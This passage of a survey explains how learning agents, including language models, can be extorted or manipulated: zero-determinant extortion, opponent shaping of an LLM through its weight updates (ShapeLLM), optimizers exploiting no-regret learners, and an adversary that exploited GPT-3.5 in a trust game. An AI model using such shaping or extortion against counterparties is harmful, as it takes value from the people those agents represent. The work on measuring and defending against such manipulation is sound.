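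The students might have needed more time to discover that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet cooperation with them rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had influenced their choices. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite outcome when the experiments lasted long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. People eventually cooperated about equally with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extorters averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. This makes sense if people refuse to cooperate as a way of bargaining, since they can't bargain with a program that will not change. The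 greater length of the experiments may also have mattered.

Extortion is harder for people than for programs. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroy cooperation.

Small language models respond differently again. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the four programs from the student experiment and played them against five open-weight models in 30-round games. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One of these, Qwen3-8B, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extorters. The gap was 33 points for a small DeepSeek model and 2 points for Olmo-3. Against extorters, the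 reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection.

Qwen3's written reasoning suggests that it defected out of short-sightedness rather than to refuse extortion. It let p be the chance that the other player would cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn 4p + 1 in the current round and cooperating only 3p, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round but ignores everything that happens afterwards. Ignoring later rounds protected Qwen3 from extortion, but also led it to spoil some of its games with generous partners. When Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round might not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen3's treatment of generous and extortionate programs widened to 80 points.

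The two models without this kind of reasoning training barely distinguished the programs. Llama-3.1-8B was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the other player had betrayed it than after both had cooperated. There would be little point in extorting such an agent, because extortion exploits agents that adjust their play to raise their own payoffs. Against a player who always cooperates, always defecting earns 5 a round, while the χ = 3 extortion strategy earns only 3.73.

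### Shaping an opponent that learns

Press and Dyson's extorter keeps the same strategy throughout. In opponent shaping, which is more general, a player chooses its actions for their effect on how the other party learns, and may change its own strategy along the way. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Ordinary learning programs treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, and in the prisoner's dilemma they end up in mutual defection. A LOLA agent calculates how its own strategy will alter the opponent's next learning step and updates its strategy accordingly. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues explain that the method requires knowledge of how the opponent learns and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's next update.

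Lu and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2022 with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS. It treats a long series of games as one larger game, in which each move sets the strategy for the next series of rounds. The opponent learns between these moves, and M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequences of strategies produce the highest total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells both episodes, notes that the researchers did not expect such complex strategies from a method with no explicit model of the opponent.

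Garcia Segura and colleagues' ShapeLLM applies the M-FOS idea to language models. Both players ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about two billion parameters. The victim's prompt contained only the rules and the previous round's moves, so lasting changes in its behavior came from weight updates after each 20-round episode. The shaper also received a running count of each outcome. After training, each pair played 100 test games.

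| Game | Two ordinary learners, average each | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other. A driver who swerves does worse than one who goes straight, but if neither swerves, they crash and both lose 5. In stag hunt, both players get the largest reward if they cooperate, though each can take a smaller, safer prize. The shaper guided its opponent to the better outcome in stag hunt, so whether the technique is harmful depends on what the shaper has to gain.

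The shaper scored 3.96 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector earned 4 rather than 5. With these payoffs, an extorter using χ = 3 could get at most 3.40, and no fixed extortion strategy could get more than about 3.67. The shaper therefore did better than Press and Dyson's method allows. Its opponent averaged 0.10 but could have got at least 1 by always defecting.

A victim that best-responded would never accept such a result, so the shaper must have exploited the way its opponent learned. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually. Opponents that began by mostly defecting needed longer encouragement. The victim may have kept cooperating because a learner that almost always cooperates gathers very little evidence about what defecting would earn. The test games do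 not show how long it would have kept cooperating if it had gone on learning.

To produce the effect, the shaper had to learn across several of its opponent's updates. Extra information alone was not enough. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode, both still ended with a score of 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma.

A victim can be shaped even when it sees its opponent's strategy. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to decide how an agent should change its strategy after each 20-round match. Once trained, the network used only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it had observed. The agent's opponent was an ordinary learner. After every match, it received the agent's exact strategy and took one step in the direction that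 would have improved its own payoff against that strategy.

Both players began by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. With the standard payoffs, those rates give the learner about 0.6 points a round and the shaper about 4.4, slightly above the 13/3 (about 4.33) that a fixed extortion strategy can approach. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the shaper's strategy frozen, the learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The ordinary learner had adjusted sensibly to each strategy it saw, but each time the shaper had already changed its strategy.

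### What happens when two extorters meet

If two players both use a fixed χ = 3 strategy, each player's average gain over 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. Sigmund and Nowak make this point in their comment on the 2012 result, and it is a reason to expect extortion to die out as it becomes common.

Extorters that are still learning can end up cooperating. Weis and colleagues build on a three-part argument for this by Meulemans and colleagues. First, an agent that faces ordinary learners does best by extorting them. Second, extortion requires making cooperation worthwhile for the other side, so when two extorters meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Third, a population with both simple opponents and capable learners therefore pushes the learners toward extortion and then, as they play each other, toward cooperation. Earlier research had assigned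 the two roles to different agents. Ordinary learners updated quickly, while the agents that shaped their learning updated slowly. Weis and colleagues asked whether one agent could fill both roles, adapting within a game through its context and between games through its weights.

Their agents played 100-round games in which each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Across 10 runs from different random starting points, the learning agents converged to cooperation with each other.

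To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against only the simple opponents, and it learned to best-respond to each one during the game. They then froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. Because the frozen agent still adapted during play, the new agent learned to extort it, pushing it into cooperating on unequal terms. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other. Within each game, the extorters' pressure made both sides more cooperative, and weight updates between games reinforced the change.

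The extorter's profit depended on how the agents had learned. Under the main training method, in which an agent predicts how the game will continue and favors moves that lead to good outcomes, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round from its frozen victim. That was slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, but much more than from mutual defection. Under a standard reinforcement-learning method called A2C, it earned about 1.25 a round. With these payoffs, χ = 3 extortion of a fully cooperative victim would earn about 1.29.

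Two variations of the experiment ended in mutual defection. In the first, the learning agents trained only with each other, not with the simple opponents. They had no need to learn to adapt to strangers, so neither could influence the other by how it played. In the second, the training pool was the same as before, but each agent received a simple opponent's probabilities at the start, or a flag marking the opponent as another learner, so it no longer had to infer from the other player's moves whom it was facing. The second variation is more informative because it leaves the mix of opponents unchanged. With the main training method, the first variation changed both the opponents and the data on which the agents had first practiced.

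The argument implies that an agent immune to extortion may also give its partners no way to draw it into cooperation, whereas two agents that can extort each other may end up cooperating. The evidence is weakest for this step from mutual extortion to cooperation. With A2C, pairs of extorters at first moved toward cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

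Lee and colleagues' results are mixed on the same point. Copies of their shaper cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, but this is weak support, because in training matches between copies each player received credit for the average of both payoffs, which directly rewards cooperation. In chicken, two older shapers, M-FOS and a successor called SHAPER, scored worse against copies of themselves than any other method in the tournament, because each had learned to go straight. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because both had trained only against ordinary learners and so had mainly learned to exploit. That is consistent with the claim that agents need practice against other capable learners. It also means that extorters who first meet after training may both refuse to yield and both do badly.

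### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, with a memory of 128 numbers, on nothing but this game. They argue that the result should carry over to large language models, which also learn from context and have trained on very varied behavior. The first part of the chain is plausible for capable models, such as the stronger ones that Wang and colleagues tested at rock-paper-scissors. The new agent learned to extort agents that reliably find the best response to whatever they face. The models that Jung and colleagues tested fell far short of this. The best response to all four of their programs was to cooperate throughout, but the reasoning models largely stopped cooperating with the extorters. Better in-context learning might therefore make a model easier to extort, unless the model also becomes better at judging when to refuse.

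Agents now in use are less likely to end up cooperating. In the experiment, cooperation emerged because both extorters kept updating their weights in response to each other. A company that deploys a language model as a purchasing agent usually keeps its weights fixed, at least during a deal, so the agent is in the same position as the frozen learner. A counterparty with access to the same model could practice against it beforehand, while the purchasing agent would have no similar chance to learn to resist. Agents that do retrain on their own dealings face the problem that Garcia Segura and colleagues demonstrated, in which the counterparty shapes the training.

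In the main method of Weis and colleagues, an agent trained on 600,000 games of 100 rounds each, in 30 phases of 20,000 games. That is easy with a tiny network but takes a lot of computation with a large language model as the opponent. A stand-in network like the one Zhang and colleagues used to train their adversary would reduce the computation. Zero-determinant extortion requires no training, only four probabilities and knowledge of the payoffs, but it does require many rounds. With the strategy in the ledger, the expected average entry can be up to 2.6 points away from balance after 10 rounds, which leaves the extorter with hardly any guarantee, and up to 0.26 after 100. Reacting twice as strongly to each entry, as the program in the student experiment did, halves these figures. A single negotiation with a few offers on each side is too short for such control, but a supplier that deals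 with the same purchasing agent every day for a year has plenty of rounds.

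## Can a better learning rule prevent manipulation?

The language model that an opponent shaper exploited would have done better by defecting every time. Learning theory offers rules that never do much worse than a simple option like that, whatever the opponent does. Some of these rules also stop an opponent from gaining by changing its behavior partway through, at least in two-player games. But they don't give the learner a fair share, and they don't help when the false information comes from the agent's own user.

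### Two kinds of regret

The regret defined earlier, which compares a learner with its best fixed action, goes by the full name of external regret. Suppose that in round t the learner plays xₜ, the opponent plays yₜ, and the learner earns u(xₜ, yₜ). With b as the fixed action,

external regret = max over b of Σₜ u(b, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ).

Swap regret compares the learner with a larger set of alternatives. A swap rule φ names a replacement for each action, such as rock wherever the learner played scissors, and leaves the timing alone:

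swap regret = max over φ of Σₜ u(φ(xₜ), yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ).

Six rounds of rock-paper-scissors illustrate the difference between external regret and swap regret. The opponent plays rock three times and then scissors three times. The learner plays paper three times, winning 3 points, and then scissors three times, which ties. Playing rock in every round would also have earned 3, while paper would have earned 0 and scissors −3, so the learner's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 3, because it would have earned 6 if it had played rock wherever it played scissors.

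A learning rule is no-regret if its external regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. The counting rule, which best-responds to how often the opponent has played each action, is not no-regret, and neither is any other rule that doesn't randomize. Hartline (2026) explains why in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. In the worst case, the action the learner is about to choose in each round earns 0 and all the others earn 1. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

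The usual remedy is to choose at random while favoring actions with a good record. Multiplicative weights, a standard rule of this kind, plays each action with a probability proportional to (1 + ε)^(U/h), where U is the total the action would have earned so far, each round's payoff is between 0 and h, and ε sets the speed of learning. With k actions and n rounds, a well-chosen ε keeps the average regret below 2h√(ln k / n). In rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs span 2 points, this bound is 0.42 points per round after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. The bound grows with h, so it guarantees little for a purchasing agent whose counterparty is waiting for one very large order to behave badly.

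### Zero-sum games and the rest

In a two-player zero-sum game, low external regret is enough to protect the learner. The opponent's moves over the whole game amount to some mix of actions, and against any mix, at least one fixed action earns the learner an average of at least v per round, where v is the value of the game (the amount that equilibrium play guarantees). A learner with total regret R over T rounds therefore averages at least v − R/T. The opponent can still plant false patterns, but over the whole game it can gain at most R more than it would if both sides played the equilibrium.

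That amount can matter in a short game. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculated it for an opponent that knows it faces multiplicative weights. In a continuous-time version of the game, the opponent can gain at most ln(m)/η in total beyond the game's value, where m is the learner's number of actions and η its learning rate. The opponent's best plan is to play one fixed mix of actions throughout, so it gains nothing by setting up an expectation and then acting against it. When the game is played over T rounds instead, the opponent can win more in some games by alternating between two mixes, and this extra gain is proportional to ηT. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces the gain from alternating but increases the ln(m)/η gain.

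In general-sum games, low external regret guarantees much less, because external regret takes the opponent's moves as given. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. It has no external regret, since cooperating against those same moves would have earned less, yet cooperating from the start would have earned 3 points a round. Any no-regret learner has to defect in nearly every round, because each time it cooperates it earns 1 or 2 points less than it would by defecting against the same move. That makes it immune to extortion, but two such learners each earn about 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating.

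*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure called Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the learner's total earnings with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to that strategy instead. Learners that minimized it reached more cooperative and more profitable outcomes in games such as stag hunt. Learners can keep this regret low only if there are limits on how much of the game's history the players' strategies use and how much the comparison strategy varies over time.

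### How an opponent beats a learner that has no regret

A no-regret learner can miss out on cooperation in a general-sum game. It can also lose to an opponent that plans ahead, which Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) call the optimizer in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg payoff of the one-round game. For this benchmark, the optimizer commits to a mix of moves rather than a strategy that reacts to the learner, so the Stackelberg payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is only 1.

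The optimizer can get essentially the Stackelberg payoff from any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action that its other actions always match or beat. It plays the Stackelberg mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best, and waits for the learner to find that reply. This involves no deception, since the optimizer profits from being predictable, and it never gets less than it would in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

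To get more, it needs a mean-based learner, which rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind the best. Let σᵢ be the total payoff action i would have earned so far. The learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever σᵢ < σⱼ − γT for some other action j, it plays i with probability at most γ. A rule is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and most other standard no-regret rules are mean-based.

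In Deng and colleagues' example game, the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer aims to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but no fixed mix that leads to this gives it a positive average payoff. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer a payoff of −2. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff against Right is zero or negative. The Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

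Now let the optimizer play Top for 100 rounds and Bottom for the next 100, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total. (Ties go the optimizer's way here.)

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Top | Left | 10, −100, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 101–110 | Bottom | Left | 0, −90, 0 | 0 | −10 |
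| 111–200 | Bottom | Right | −90, 0, 0 | 180 | 0 |

The optimizer earns 0.9 a round in a game where no fixed mix of actions could earn it anything. Mid would have earned the learner 1 point in each of the last 90 rounds, but the learner avoids it because Mid would have lost 100 points during the first phase. Mid's total returns to zero just as the game ends. The learner finishes with 0, the same as if it had played Mid or Right in every round, so it has no external regret.

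The trick works only if the learner has at least three actions. With two, the learner's possible swaps are always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging them, and the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets. A no-regret learner with two actions therefore has no swap regret, and Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff against such a learner.

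### Separate records for each action

Swap regret measures the learner's mistake in the last 90 rounds. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained the learner 90 points, so its swap regret is 90. Hartline explains how a no-swap-regret learner escapes this manipulation. It keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid is ahead from the first round. It soon moves to Mid, and the optimizer starts losing 2 points a round.

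The general proof also groups rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is low, each action b is close to a best response to the optimizer's mix of moves in the rounds where the learner played b. The Stackelberg payoff is the most that the optimizer can earn from any mix when the learner best-responds, so the optimizer can't average much more than that in any group. A method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour converts any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one, so a designer can start from an existing rule.

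The protection can take a long time to arrive. Hartline shows that the optimizer's average payoff is at most the Stackelberg payoff plus C × r, where r is the learner's average swap regret and C depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large. In one game, the learner gains only ε by choosing the action that hurts the optimizer. With ε at 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.005 lets the optimizer earn 0.5 a round, although its Stackelberg payoff is 0. The learner loses only 0.005 a round. Such large gains arise when the learner is nearly indifferent between actions, and they matter more to a regulator or a rival than to the learner.

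The theorem also covers only games in which both sides know the payoffs and move once per round. Preventing manipulation requires stronger conditions than low swap regret when players have private information or make several moves in turn, and negotiation usually involves both.

### A seller who gives the goods away

The work on optimizers began with *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). They were interested in advertising auctions, where earlier research had found that most bidders on Bing behave much like no-regret learners. In their example, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest, so its average value is 1/2. The best fixed price brings the seller 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

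The seller can do better by accepting only bids of 0, which win nothing, and bids of 1, which win the item. A winning bidder pays nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 per round after that. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value it might have.

| Value to the buyer | Gain per round from bidding 1, rounds 1–600 | Gain per round, rounds 601–1,200 | Bids 1 until round |
|---|---|---|---|
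| 1/4 | +1/4 | −3/4 | 800 |
| 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 1,200 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 1,200 |

The seller sells every item from round 601 to round 800 and half of the later ones, for a total of 400. It can collect nearly all of the items' full value of 600 by offering more bids and carefully timing their good and bad periods. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues extended this result to several competing buyers in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023).

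A buyer would avoid this trap by never bidding more than the item is worth to it, but Braverman and colleagues found another trap that works on such a buyer. The seller accepts bids of 1/2 in every round but refuses bids of 1/4 for the first 400 rounds and accepts them afterwards. Winners pay what they bid. When the item is worth 1 to the buyer, it keeps bidding 1/2 for the last 800 rounds, although 1/4 would have won, because the total payoff from bidding 1/2 over all rounds so far is higher. The seller collects 350 in total.

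The solution is again to change what the learner compares itself with. In the first scheme, a buyer with value 1/2 would have done better to stop bidding at round 800, as it did at value 1/4. Braverman and colleagues built a rule that has no regret relative to the buyer's own behavior at lower values. Against this rule, the seller cannot earn more in the long run than it would by setting the best fixed price.

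*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that even multiplicative weights can be safe if a bidder uses it to adjust a single strategy covering all its possible values. The strategy never assigns a lower bid to a higher value, and the bidder describes it by the share of possible values assigned to each bid. The learning rule then uses information on how the bidder's profit would change if those shares changed. If all bidders do this, the auctioneer's average revenue can't exceed that of the best one-round auction by more than an amount that shrinks toward zero over time, even if the auctioneer changes the format every round. Each format must let bidders pay nothing by bidding zero, and a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning.

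### Is there a best rule?

A learner that doesn't know what its counterparty wants can't choose the rule that does best against it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) uses a weaker standard. One learning rule dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible optimizer, ignoring per-round differences that shrink to zero as the game gets longer, and clearly better against some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

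A learning rule can be treated as a menu. Each way of playing against the rule leads to some long-run frequency of each pair of moves, and the optimizer picks the outcome it likes best. Multiplicative weights is dominated in large classes of games, so a learner using it could switch to a better rule without knowing whom it will face. Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other rule dominates it. These rules all have the same menu, which is contained in the menu of every no-regret rule, so they leave an optimizer the fewest options of any no-regret rule.

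Giving the optimizer fewer options can also lower the learner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting earns more than tit-for-tat against a partner that always cooperates, but less against one that cooperates only to keep the other player cooperating. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract settings in which both parties do better when the learner uses a manipulable rule. They suggest that a designer start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes the learner would welcome. This fits the earlier finding that an agent nobody can influence may be hard to cooperate with.

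With several learners, the theoretical guarantees weaken for both the optimizer and the learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an optimizer facing two or more learners may get less than its Stackelberg payoff, because the learners can settle into a pattern among themselves that is bad for the optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the same marketplace owner. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may still gain by varying its behavior over time. The researchers constructed rules that prevent this when all the sellers adopt them, but each round requires computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. They prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for no-regret learners that can't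 share random numbers, as competitors often can't.

### Hard to optimize, easy to exploit

A learner may be protected if its opponent can't work out how to exploit it. Against a mean-based learner, Deng and colleagues reduce the optimizer's task to steering a list of running totals, one for each of the learner's actions, since those totals all but determine what the learner does next. They left open how to find the best path. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time program will fall short of the best possible total by at least a fixed amount per round in some games against multiplicative weights. The proof turns a version of the traveling salesman problem, in which all distances are 1 or 2, into a game. A good plan for the game would give a better route than any efficient method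 is believed able to find.

This result protects a learner only from an opponent that wants nearly the best possible outcome in the hardest games. A deceiver is usually satisfied with doing better than it would by playing honestly. The plan of 100 rounds of Top and 100 of Bottom required no search, and the seller's scheme for extracting nearly the full value of the goods does not require the seller to know how the buyer's values are distributed. Assos and colleagues list cases for which researchers have found efficient methods, including auctions, contracts, games with two actions per player, and learners with short memories. These cases cover much of the commerce in which purchasing agents are likely to work. A deceiver also does not have to solve the problem exactly. The adversary that took 377 units from GPT-3.5 in the trust game learned its plan by trial and error.

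### Misleading one's own agent

Users can create false signals without changing the learning rule. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a setting in which users give their software agents some facts about their business, and the agents then play a repeated game for them using no-regret rules. It finds that users often gain by lying to their own agents.

In its clearest example, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully to their agents, each agent settles on an output of 1/6, and each firm makes a profit of 1/36. If the first firm instead tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The first firm's profit rises by 12.5%, to 1/32, while the rival's falls by 44%,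 to 1/64.

A better learning rule for the rival would not change this. The rival's agent has correctly learned how much the other agent produces and plays its best response. The payoff of 1/32 is exactly the Stackelberg payoff of this game, which even a no-swap-regret learner concedes. By misreporting its cost, the firm commits its agent to an aggressive policy that the firm could not otherwise credibly maintain. Studying the behavior of the firm's agent for signs of bluffing would reveal little, because the agent is pursuing the goal it was given.

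If both firms do this, each reports a cost of 2/5, their agents overproduce, and each earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been truthful. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that a player with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, gains from misreporting whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium and it has enough freedom in what to report. In companion work, they found the same incentive in second-price auctions, which economists value because a person bidding directly has no reason to lie.

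### Do language models learn like this?

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, which measured the external regret of GPT-4 and several other models. Before each choice, the prompt listed the loss or payoff from every action in every past round. The researchers asked for a set of probabilities but didn't mention regret or explain how to use the history. In most of the tests, which included six standard two-player games and 100 random games with three or four players, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as the definition of no-regret requires.

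In 500-round tests with random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly in proportion to T^0.85, where T is the number of rounds. That is only slightly slower than linear growth, while the regret of a standard no-regret rule grew roughly as T^0.6. Doubling the length of the game would multiply the model's regret by about 1.8 and the standard rule's by about 1.5. GPT-4 also failed against an adversary that looked at its probabilities in each round and penalized whichever action it favored. A good learner would have kept its probabilities close to equal.

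When the models explained their choices, they tended to cite the sum or average of past results and to add some randomness. Park and colleagues connect this to follow-the-perturbed-leader, a mean-based no-regret rule. If the models do behave like this rule, their low regret in these tests is little evidence that they resist manipulation, since the learner in the game with Left, Mid and Right also had no external regret. But GPT-4 was not purely mean-based. When the better action alternated from round to round, it detected the pattern, which it could not have done from running totals alone.

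The agent's performance depended heavily on what its software put in the prompt. In one test, losses alternated for a while and then settled on a single bad action. GPT-4 beat every fixed action when it saw the full history, but did much worse than the standard rules when it saw only the total loss for each action. Designers often compress an agent's memory into scores or summaries to save space, which may push a capable model toward the kind of learning an optimizer can exploit.

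Other experiments found less learning of any kind. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), models bid in 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions. In the first-price version, their average bidding deviation was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compared language-model sellers with standard learning algorithms in a market where preferences change suddenly. The models revised their prices only weakly after the change, and some bid at cost or gave up. Slow revision would help an optimizer that had already taught a model a false pattern, but weak learning would also make that pattern harder to teach in the first place.

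These results don't settle how current agents would fare against a planned deception. Park and colleagues tested models that are now generations old, mostly using losses fixed in advance or games among learners. Kang's newer experiments paired Qwen 3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, with copies of itself, so neither side was trying to exploit the other's learning. A more direct test would be to play the two-phase game against a current model and measure its swap regret.

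Developers could also train models directly for low regret. Park and colleagues proposed a training objective that penalizes regret, and small models trained on it handled the cases where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) does the same for swap regret and proves that the training can produce a no-swap-regret rule. The proof covers a model with one self-attention layer, whereas language models stack many, and it assumes a fixed list of actions. A purchasing agent in a negotiation has no such list because it can word an offer in countless ways. Its designer would first have to decide which of its choices count as the same action.

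## How far can an agent exploit others without becoming exploitable?

A learning rule protects an agent by updating its strategy after each round. An agent can also protect itself before a round by calculating the most an opponent could win against a strategy and rejecting the strategy if that amount is too high. In a two-player zero-sum game that the agent can solve, this often lets it win a good share of the profit available from a weak opponent while taking on little of the risk.

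Against the rock-heavy opponent from the earlier rock-paper-scissors example (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors), the equilibrium mix earns nothing and risks nothing, while always playing paper earns 0.25 a round and risks 1. The simplest compromise is to choose randomly between the two each round. An agent that plays paper a third of the time and the equilibrium mix otherwise earns 0.083 and risks 0.333. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time carries the same risk but earns 0.167.

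| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain per round against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

These are the best strategies at each level of exploitability. Plotting their gain against their exploitability gives a curve that rises steeply and then more slowly, so the first third of the exploitability brings two thirds of the gain. The agent first replaces scissors, its worst move against this opponent, with paper, which raises the gain half as much as it raises the exploitability. Once the agent has stopped playing scissors, it can only replace rock with paper, which raises the gain an eighth as much as it raises the exploitability.

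### Restricted responses

In larger games, nobody can find this curve by hand. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a practical method called the restricted Nash response. The agent starts with a model of its opponent and solves a modified game. In that game, the opponent has to follow the model with probability p, and the rest of the time it is free to play whatever hurts the agent most. The agent therefore chooses the strategy σ that maximizes

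p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × (the lowest u(σ, τ) over all opponent strategies τ),

where u is the agent's expected payoff. With p at 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with p at 1, it is a best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues had in mind a poker program that returns in a new version and plays perhaps 75% of hands as before. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007), a thesis from the same year, describes the worst case, in which the new version mostly behaves like the old one but sometimes acts to punish anyone trying to exploit it. This also fairly describes an agent that deceives its opponents.

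Against the rock-heavy opponent, the restricted response is the equilibrium mix for any p below 2/3, because the opponent's free moves can include enough paper and scissors to offset its extra rock, leaving nothing to exploit. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the response is one third rock and two thirds paper, and above 8/9 it is all paper. The response jumps because the game has so few moves. Poker has many decision points, so small changes in p can produce many intermediate strategies.

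Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the model than the restricted response does. The restricted response maximizes a weighted sum of its payoff against the model and its worst-case payoff. A strategy that did at least as well in the worst case and better against the model would have a higher sum, which is impossible. So choosing randomly between an equilibrium strategy and a best response can never earn more against the model than a restricted response with the same exploitability.

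### What it earns at poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. They treated similar hands as identical to get a smaller game of about 6 billion states, which they could solve approximately. They measured results in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

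They recorded seven existing poker programs over millions of hands, built a model of each, and calculated a best response and a restricted response to it. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that exploitability in the smaller game was about 100 millibets. Every strategy then played all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5. The table gives results for four of the seven.

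| Program modeled | CFR5 wins | Best response wins | Its worst result against the others | Restricted response wins | Its worst result against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |

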